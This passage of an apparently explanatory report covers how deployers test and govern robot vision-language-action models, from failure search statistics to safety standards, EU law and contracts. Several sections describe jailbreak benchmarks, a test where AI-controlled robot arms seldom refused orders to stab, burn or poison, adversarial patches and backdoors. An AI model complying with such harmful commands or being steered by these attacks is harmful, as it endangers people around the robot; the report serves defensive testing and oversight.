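The score in step 2 has to be a graded measure, such as a distance. If the robot passes all 100 scenes, pass-or-fail scores would all be the same and couldn't guide the search. Bayesian optimisation, another standard method, fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose each new scene. It suits slow simulators because it needs fewer runs, but it works poorly when there are many settings to vary.

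Twenty rounds of 100 runs, with 60 model calls per run, require 120,000 calls. At 100 milliseconds per call, they take 3.3 hours, plus the simulator's computing time.

Searching makes failures look more common than they are, but a correction called importance sampling can turn the results into a rate. If the workplace produces scene $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the tester draws it with probability $Q(x)$, the estimated failure rate from $N$ runs is

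$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $\mathrm{fail}(x_i)$ is 1 if the robot failed in scene $x_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose glare from a window affects 1% of real tasks, and the tester includes it in half of 200 runs. The robot fails 20 times with glare and never without it. Each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.2%. But the 100 runs without glare are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 3% in ordinary light, which accounts for 99% of real tasks. The tester also has to find out how often glare occurs, perhaps by counting it in old camera recordings.

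### How well simulated failures predict real ones

There is little evidence on whether VLA failures found in simulation also occur on real robots, and it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5 with a knife on top of the object the robot had to pick up and cups along its path. Without these hazards, the policies had succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at the three tasks. With them, the policies grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task. This confirms that such failures happen outside the simulator, but it doesn't show what share of the simulated scenes would cause failures in reality.

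Simulation can also miss failures. In *Phantom Menace*, simulated camera disturbances did little harm to π0, but a laser pointed at a real camera made π0 fail every time. The two tests weren't equivalent, because the simulated disturbances were of medium strength. Deployers also have difficulty choosing how strong to make a simulated disturbance.

A simulated copy of the actual workplace should predict failures better than a standard benchmark. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes how Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon can build one from a robot's camera feed, a video filmed from a person's viewpoint or a hand-drawn sketch. The copy may look right but get the weight of a box or the grip of a rubber finger wrong. The closed VLA may also behave differently in simulation because rendered images don't look like photographs. A deployer should compare the VLA's success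 on easy tasks in simulation and in reality before searching for failures.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses an image generator, Imagen 3, to edit camera images instead of rendering the scene from scratch. It changes the surroundings in each image according to a written description, and aims to predict how the robot would cope without having to create those surroundings. With query access, a deployer could send the original and edited images to the VLA and look more closely at changes that alter its actions a lot. A single edited image can't show whether the robot would recover from a mistake a second later.

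A deployer can measure the simulator's accuracy by running the same $n$ scenes in both places. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the real robot fails in scene $i$, and $s_i$ be 1 if the simulated one does. With $N$ further simulated scenes, the estimated real failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i).$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate and the second corrects it. Suppose the robot really fails in 10% of scenes, and the simulator gets 4% of scenes wrong, equally often in each direction. With 100 paired scenes and a very large $N$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.04/100}$, or 2 percentage points. Without the simulator it would be $\sqrt{0.09/100}$, or 3 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 125 more real trials. If the simulator gets more than 9% of scenes wrong, this formula gives a larger standard error than using the real trials alone.

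The formula is much less useful for rare failures. If the real robot fails once in 1,000 runs for a reason the simulator doesn't model, finding that failure takes as many real runs as it would without the formula.

### The ASIMOV safety benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series of benchmarks tests whether AI models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first benchmark in 2025, along with a way to use real-world data to generate a "constitution", a written set of rules for a robot. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases.

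Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, from reports of real injuries and from operating limits for robots. They used generative models to turn these into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. ASIMOV-2.0 has three parts, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots. ASIMOV-Injury tests whether a model can identify a risk and estimate how severe the injury would be. ASIMOV-Constraints tests whether it stays within the limits of a particular robot, such as its maximum force. ASIMOV-Video tests whether it detects danger developing in a video.

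Every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced these. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about a robot's constraints, which gave the best results on that part.

Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic with the Gemini Robotics 2 family in July. It tests the planner in its actual role by checking whether the planner refuses to call a VLA for an unsafe action and asks a person for help.

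The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. It contains hundreds of harmful prompts disguised as normal requests, covering dozens of situations. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report that attributes the figures to Google's blog. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also gives the 99.5% for Argon and says the benchmark is open source.

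The improvement is large, but a fixed list of prompts can't measure how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying new ones. Conceptual deception, for example, usually succeeded against an older Gemini planner in Yeke and colleagues' tests. Deployers can run an open benchmark's prompts themselves, but developers can also train on them. Reports of jailbreak resistance should also include the share of harmless requests that the model accepts, as *RoboJailBench* does.

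A deployer who uses ER 2 should plan with the 82%, since the 99.5% is for a different model. Neither score is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that moves the arm. ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests whether a model recognises a harmful request, not how an arm moves. The VLA may also receive instructions that never passed through the planner. Even when the planner approves a harmless request, the VLA can make the arm pick up the wrong bottle or hit someone with its elbow. The planner's score also doesn't reflect the effect of a patch that misleads the VLA's vision encoder.

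Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat may not refuse them when controlling a robot. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test by the group Robocurve. Robocurve put GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 in control of real two-armed robots and gave them five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time. The other 280 trials produced two refusals. The refusal count doesn't measure how often the robots completed the harmful tasks, since a robot that doesn't refuse can still fail through clumsiness.

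### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a robot fails in each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a deployer to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this probability has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

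The inequality sign flips in the last step because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For small $p$, the required number of trials is roughly $3/p$. The last column of the table assumes two minutes per trial, including resetting the scene.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failure | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
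| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A deployer can still rule out a 1% failure rate if one trial fails, but this takes 473 trials instead of 299. The deployer has to plan for that possibility before testing starts, because extending the test after seeing a failure changes the chance of wrongly ruling out the 1% rate.

A robot that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than about once in 2,800 trials. A deployer who expects a robot to be only slightly better than the requirement should plan for many more trials and allow a few failures.

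A person or an automated judge also has to detect the failures. Rao describes using Argon to label recordings of robot runs, which would greatly reduce how much people have to watch. If the judge misses a share $m$ of the failures, the robot appears to succeed with probability $1-p(1-m)$, so the limit grows from $p$ to $p/(1-m)$. For example, if the judge misses one failure in five, a limit of 1% becomes 1.25%. False alarms mainly create extra work. A judge that wrongly reports failure in 1% of successful runs would produce about 30 such reports in 2,995 trials, and a person would have to check each one.

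The count also depends on what the deployer means by failure. A robot that drops one part in 50 may never have touched a person. The deployer should define collisions, wrong objects and unfinished tasks separately before starting, and calculate a limit for each.

### What a success rate of 96% means

A robot that succeeds in 48 of 50 trials has a measured success rate of 96%. Its true rate could be considerably lower or higher. The usual exact 95% interval contains every success rate $s$ at which the result would not be too surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which 48 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

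$$\sum_{k=48}^{50}\binom{50}{k}s^k(1-s)^{50-k} = 0.025,$$

which gives $s$ = 86.3%. Its upper end is the rate at which 48 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 99.5%. The robot might therefore fail about once in 7 tasks or once in 200.

Google reports a 96% success rate for a pilot with Mercedes-Benz. According to 凤凰网, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into sorted containers. The pilot ran on working lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网 reports that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long each task took or the pace of the line. Without the number of trials, outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval for the success rate.

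| If the 96% came from | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 24 of 25 trials | 79.6% to 99.9% |
| 48 of 50 trials | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| 480 of 500 trials | 93.9% to 97.5% |
| 4,800 of 5,000 trials | 95.4% to 96.5% |

It is also unclear what Google counts as one attempt. If it is a single bracket, all 20 brackets in a container would be right only $0.96^{20}$, or 44%, of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. If it is a whole container of 20, each bracket would be right about 99.8% of the time.

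The 96% figure measures the combined performance of a Gemini Robotics ER model, which kept track of the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the arms and hands. A deployer who uses the VLA with a different planner can't assume the same rate. The figure also doesn't show how many of the failures were dangerous, such as a bracket dropped on someone's foot, and how many might only have stopped the line, such as a bracket put in the wrong container.

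### Trials that resemble one another

The formulas above assume that trials are independent, which is rarely quite true. Thirty trials in one afternoon share the same light, camera position and operator. If testers run $m$ trials per session, and the results of two trials in the same session have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ trials provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

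independent ones. With 300 trials in ten sessions of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 77. A perfect result would then rule out a failure rate of 3.8%, not 1%. In the extreme case, something about the day decides every result, and ten sessions count as ten trials. Ten successes can't rule out a failure rate of 25%.

Spreading the same 300 trials over 60 sessions of five would raise the effective number of trials to 214 and require only some extra setup. A deployer can also draw the starting positions and objects at random instead of letting an operator choose them, since operators soon learn which positions the robot handles well.

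Changed conditions affect the result even when the trials are independent. The overall failure rate is an average over conditions,

$$p = \sum_c w_c\,p_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of tasks done in condition $c$ and $p_c$ is the failure rate there. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of tasks in daylight and 10% at dusk. If a tenth of the summer's tasks fall at dusk, the overall rate is 1.9%. In winter, with half of them at dusk, it is 5.5%, although neither the robot nor the model has changed. Recording results separately for each condition lets the deployer recalculate the rate when the mix changes. It can't help with a condition that nobody tested.

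### Deciding when to stop

Checking the results after every trial and stopping when they look good makes a lucky pass more likely, and so does restarting after a failure. A team might plan 299 trials, see a failure at trial 150, adjust the camera and start again. If the adjustment made no difference and the true failure rate is 1%, each new attempt has a 5% chance of completing all 299 trials without a failure. Over five attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The team should report every attempt, including those it abandoned.

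Sequential testing permits a check after every trial because it takes the repeated checking into account. In Wald's classic version, the deployer names an acceptable failure rate $p_0$ and an unacceptable one $p_1$. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, they compute how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

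For error rates of about 5% in each direction, testers accept the robot when $\Lambda$ falls to 1/19, reject it when $\Lambda$ reaches 19, and keep testing while $\Lambda$ is between those values.

With $p_0$ = 1% and $p_1$ = 5%, each failure multiplies $\Lambda$ by 5 and each success multiplies it by 0.96. A robot that never fails passes after 72 trials, and one that fails once passes after 112. Three failures in the first 48 trials are enough to reject a robot. The test therefore usually rejects a bad robot quickly, which saves time and may prevent some breakage. The test assumes that trials are independent and that the model stays the same throughout.

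### Evidence from an older version

Success rates can change a lot between versions. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, compares Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an earlier model on single tasks. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Trial results from an old model can therefore reveal little about a new one. An update could also lower success on some other task by just as much, and a company has less reason to advertise a drop.

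A deployer who believes that two versions are similar can give the old trials partial weight. If each old trial counts as a share $w$ of a new one, the requirement for a 1% limit becomes

$$w\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}} \ge 299,$$

provided that no trial failed. With 1,000 old trials and $w$ = 0.1, the deployer needs 199 new ones. But $w$ is a judgement, and query access gives little basis for it. Comparing the two versions' actions on stored images can show that they differ, yet even a small difference in actions could matter in a tight space. For a claim about people's safety, the cautious choice is $w$ = 0.

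Running both versions in the same scenes makes the comparison fairer but doesn't save many trials. To show with 95% confidence that the old version succeeds and the new one fails in less than 1% of scenes, a deployer needs 299 random scenes with no such case. A simulator can run that many overnight, which makes it more useful for comparing versions than for estimating the real failure rate.

The instructions and scenes that made the old version fail are worth keeping, since many of them also make other models fail. The deployer can rerun them on the new version and learn within an hour or so whether it fails on them too. If it passes them all, the provider may have fixed only those particular cases, so the deployer still needs a new search for other failures.

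Notice periods limit how much testing a deployer can do before a model changes. Google's customers had about a month to move to ER 2. At two minutes per trial and eight hours a day, one robot can complete 2,995 trials within that month, in 12 or 13 working days. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take the same robot about 125 working days, and the provider may have released another version by then.

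## Provider documents, outside audits, standards and law

A deployer's own tests cover one version of a model in one workplace. For anything else, such as where the training data came from or how the model behaves on other robots, the deployer depends on the provider's documents, any outside audits, and what standards and laws require of each company.

### The model card of Gemini Robotics On-Device 2

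A model card is a developer's short description of a model's training, test results and limits. The only results in the card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 are success rates on the Dexmate and SO101 robots, and the card omits the number of attempts. Every percentage on the graphs is a multiple of 1/45, so each may come from 45 attempts. If so, the Dexmate's 75.6% means 34 successes, and the true rate could be from about 60% to 87%.

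Google DeepMind also ran safety evaluations and red-teaming on specific robots, and tracked collision rates, motion quality and robustness in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't name those robots or publish the results. It describes the training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data, which is too little to judge the risk of poisoning. The card contains no results for adversarial patches, altered instructions or backdoors.

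Google DeepMind built the model on its on-device Gemma models, and Google publishes the weights of the Gemma family. The card doesn't identify the exact base model, but it narrows the list of models on which both deployers and attackers can build test patches.

The evaluations mostly covered standing two-armed robots, and Google DeepMind says the card does not cover mobile robots or whole-body control. A deployer who runs the model on a robot with a moving base therefore has almost no safety evidence from the provider.

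Google DeepMind recommends adding three layers of protection, which are an embodied-reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, and safety functions built into the hardware. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) also recommended red-teaming at all levels for the first On-Device model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* for that model listed hallucination, poor robustness to the surroundings and new jailbreaks as risks. The 2026 card omits that list, but the experiments on newer VLAs give no reason to think the risks have gone.

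### A planner as a safety layer

Google's candidate for the reasoning layer is Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu report that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind forbids using ER 2 for safety-critical work and warns that its models' ability to detect people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

"Safety-rated" has a precise meaning in machine control. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems. At that level, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by trials alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years on one robot. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, and add duplicate channels and self-checks. Nobody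 has comparable data on how often a neural network fails to detect a person in, for example, an unusual coat. ER 2 may still prevent some accidents, but people's safety shouldn't depend on it.

### What the terms of use allow

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) apply to ER 2 and to any other model on the same interface that can control robots. Google does not warrant that such a model will work safely with a customer's hardware, and operating one is "completely at your own risk". Customers may not use these models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation, and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

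A factory arm working beside people could easily fit that description. But Google asks only for discretion in commercial and public settings, and Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt ER 2 from a rule that limits preview models to testing. So commercial use is possible, but the deployer has to judge whether a job is safety-critical, and would be wise to get Google's answer on that in writing.

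Three other clauses affect the defences in earlier sections.

- **Testing.** Customers may not bypass safety features, or try to reverse-engineer or extract the model. A jailbreak test does the former by design, and 200,000 near-identical queries may look like the latter. A deployer needs written permission for both.
- **Logs.** For paid services, Google keeps inputs and outputs for an unspecified "limited period", to detect misuse and meet legal duties. A deployer who may have to reconstruct an accident needs their own record of every image, instruction and action.
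- **People on camera.** In its developer guide, Google requires customers to notify identifiable people near the robot and obtain their consent, and suggests blurring faces. Blurring alters the model's input, so the deployer should test the robot with it switched on.

Physical Intelligence appears not to have published terms for its hosted service, so its customers have to rely on their own contracts for limits on use, logging and notice of updates.

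The *Robot Operating Terms of Service* from Intrinsic, a robot-software company founded within Alphabet, are a fuller public example. They require customers to write safety procedures, test their robots at key points, respond to malfunctions and train staff. Intrinsic gives advance notice of updates, and customers must install critical ones within 15 days. If they don't, Intrinsic may suspend their access or install the update itself. Fifteen days include about 11 working days, slightly too few for one robot to complete enough new trials to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. The customer alone is responsible for claims by its own customers and other third parties.

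### The debate over audit access

An outside auditor could fill some of the gaps in a model card, but only with enough access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why queries alone are not enough. There are too many inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and backdoors. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a planner refuses a harmful request, they can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter in front of the model did. And a developer who knows the test can correct the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

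Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently, and withstanding these gradient-based attacks justifies more confidence in a model. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

The robot experiments support their argument more strongly for hidden faults than for ordinary ones. Access to the VLA's hidden states helped far more in catching backdoors such as BadVLA than in predicting ordinary failures. For ordinary failures, the hidden states of a public ancestor model worked almost as well in simulation. An auditor with limited bargaining power should therefore ask first for help with backdoors, including access to the training data.

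*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in use. Black-box tests work on any model, with less risk to the developer. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The claim that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly holds for a VLA given stored images, but not for physical trials, where someone has to reset the scene each time.

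Providers' main objection to opening a model is that its weights could leak. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights. Auditors could also work at a secure site, under legal penalties for leaks.

Two papers from 2026 develop this idea for general-purpose AI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access and suggests the fullest for cases such as a sudden jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for at least black-box access, preferably with control over settings such as temperature, and for deeper access on high-stakes questions. It notes that access still depends on the developer's discretion. The EU's code of practice for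 general-purpose models asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that leaves much open to negotiation. None of these documents gives the customer of a robot model a right to an audit.

### Tests that the provider runs on request

A provider who won't open the model could run an auditor's tests internally. For adversarial patches, this might work as follows.

1. The auditor specifies the scenes, the patch size and the attack method.
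2. The provider uses gradients to build patches against the exact version it serves, and returns the patches with their success rates.
3. The auditor prints a random selection and tests them through the ordinary interface.
4. The auditor compares them with patches built on public models.

Step 4 checks the provider's effort. If patches built with the model's own gradients do less damage than patches transferred from OpenVLA, the provider probably didn't search hard enough. This procedure gives the deployer much of the benefit of a white-box attack while the weights stay with the provider. Publishing the patches would be dangerous, so the contract should say who may hold them. The procedure is a suggestion, and there seems to be no public example of it for a robot model.

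### Standards that assess the application

Another reply to Casper and colleagues is that people's safety need not depend on the model at all. Industrial robot standards largely take this approach. *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026) describes the February 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, as its first major overhaul in 14 years. The revision drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application, meaning a particular robot with its tool, task and surroundings. It also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people.

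One of the methods in ISO/TS 15066 is speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C + Z,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react and $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop. $B$ is the braking distance, $C$ is how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them, and $Z$ covers measurement errors. The model doesn't appear in the formula, so an assessor can check the distance without opening it.

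Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that approaches at 0.5 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and that $C$ and $Z$ add up to 0.10 m. If a laser scanner triggers the stop in 0.1 seconds, the required distance is 0.87 m. If the stop depended on a hosted planner that took a second to reply, the distance would have to be almost 2.8 m, even if the planner detected every person.

Reichwein, who runs a consultancy, argues that robot foundation models and the standard are moving in opposite directions. A provider can transfer a model to a new body within hours, but the safety assessment covers only the old body. A new hand changes the gripping force and the places where fingers can get trapped, so someone has to assess the robot again.

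That is right, but he goes too far in claiming that a transferable model cannot fit within the standard. A deployer can assess one application, treat the model as an unreliable source of commands and enforce the limits outside the model. Reichwein recommends this design himself, with a simple layer of fixed limits that can block any motion and "must not interpret" what it blocks. A laser scanner meets that condition, but RoboGuard doesn't, because a language model writes its rules.

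Safety standards cover walking robots less well than other robots. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safer, but it makes a humanoid fall over. According to Reichwein, ISO 10218 is written for machines that stay upright when they stop, and the standard for legged robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in July 2026.

### What European law asks

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and covers software, autonomous behaviour and cybersecurity as well as mechanical hazards. The regulation's duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, who has to assess the risks before anyone uses the machine. The deployer can be the manufacturer, since a company that buys an arm, connects it to a hosted model and uses the result in its own factory may have manufactured a machine for its own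 use.

The AI Act would have added separate duties for high-risk AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and removed machinery almost entirely from their scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. Department for the Economy (2026), a Northern Ireland government note, lists what those requirements must cover, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

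| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| By 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI within the Machinery Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without its AI-specific requirements for up to 18 months. Manufacturers still have to meet its general safety requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises them to base risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards appear.

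Whether a VLA counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose malfunction endangers them. The amendment's preamble excludes systems intended solely for automation. A VLA that only moves parts therefore seems to fall outside the first half of the definition, but it could fall within the second if its mistakes can hurt someone. A deployer can argue more convincingly that they can't hurt anyone if independent safety functions stop the arm whatever the VLA commands.

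The Machinery Regulation provides another reason to keep the model out of the safety functions. EUbusiness reports that six categories of machinery need certification by an outside body. One covers safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and another covers machines with such systems built in. It is less clear whether these categories include a model whose weights stay fixed while it runs.

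### Who has to share information

The AI Act uses "provider" for whoever puts a complete AI system on the market under their own name. For a robot, the provider is often the company that assembles it, in which case the firm that trained the VLA is only a supplier. Article 25 requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give the provider. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs.

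Neither article is on the list that the Commission must carry over to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces that list, which contains the technical requirements for high-risk systems and four articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. The Commission could still add a duty for suppliers to cooperate, but a robot manufacturer can't count on one. If the manufacturer must document how the VLA was tested, it must still do so even if the VLA's provider won't share that information.

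The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of connected products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. It also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed. A robot maker that hosts its own VLA would probably be covered. A maker that rents a general model from another company may not have "designed" the model, though it must still take care when choosing components. The Act could lead to earlier warnings about stolen credentials or tampered servers, but it doesn't require a VLA to withstand every kind of adversarial patch.

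Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever carries out a digital change, such as a model update, can become responsible as a manufacturer if the original manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures. A new model version is much less likely to have that effect if the original risk assessment already assumes that the model may return any action at any time.

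### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For an arm that runs a closed VLA in a fenced-off part of a factory, a safety case could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before a person can reach it, whatever the model returns | Safety-rated scanner, measured stopping distances | Still holds |
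| The arm keeps hold of its load and stops if the connection fails | Trials with the network cut at random moments | Still holds if the local software is unchanged |
| The robot attempts only approved jobs | Fixed list of instructions | Holds for the instructions sent, not for what the VLA does with them |
| It damages or misplaces fewer than 1% of parts | 299 independent trials without a failure | Needs new trials |
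| The model is the one the deployer tested | Version pinning, daily comparison of actions | Needs a new reference |
| The model contains no backdoor | None that is sufficient | Cannot be claimed |

The first claim limits much of the harm that a backdoor could do to people, which partly makes up for the last row. It also allows a far lower risk figure than trials do. The safety case should assume that the VLA commands a collision at every opportunity, since an attacker might make it do so. People are then at risk only when the protective function fails. If that function has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year has at most a 0.2% chance of such a failure each year. By contrast, 299 perfect trials of a one-minute task are compatible with an average of one failure every 100 minutes.

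This calculation requires the protective function to have sensors independent of the VLA's cameras. It also leaves out harms that a distance sensor can't detect, such as bleach in a drinking glass. For those harms, the deployer has to limit the jobs and objects available to the robot and make a weaker claim.

### What to obtain by contract

Most of the missing facts are ones the provider already has or could produce cheaply.

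| Fact or right | Why the deployer needs it |
|---|---|
| A fixed version, with notice of updates long enough to repeat the trials | Test results lapse when the model changes |
| A way to verify the version, and to fix the random seed | Detecting silent changes and repeating failures |
| The ancestor model's name, in confidence | Choosing test patches |
| Numbers of attempts and collisions behind the model card, for each robot | Calculating confidence intervals |
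| The sources of the robot training data, and any backdoor checks | Queries alone can't establish these |
| Permission to red-team, and gradient-based tests on request | Standard terms may forbid the tests |
| Notice of attacks and serious failures at other customers, within days | The same patch may work on both robots |
| Preserved logs after an accident | Ordinary retention may be too short |
| Written agreement that the intended job is permitted | Safety-critical clauses are broad |
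| Limits on delay and outages, and a division of liability | The fallback controller and the insurer both need them |

Automatic security updates can conflict with keeping the model version fixed. A reasonable compromise is to let the provider patch its servers immediately but keep the weights unchanged, and to let the deployer stop the robot if the provider has to replace the weights urgently.

A small company may have to accept standard terms and get almost none of this. It can still use the closed model behind a fence and with a safety-rated stop, for jobs in which the worst result is a spoiled part. A weaker model with open weights may be easier to justify for work where the robot must touch people or where choosing the wrong object could injure someone.
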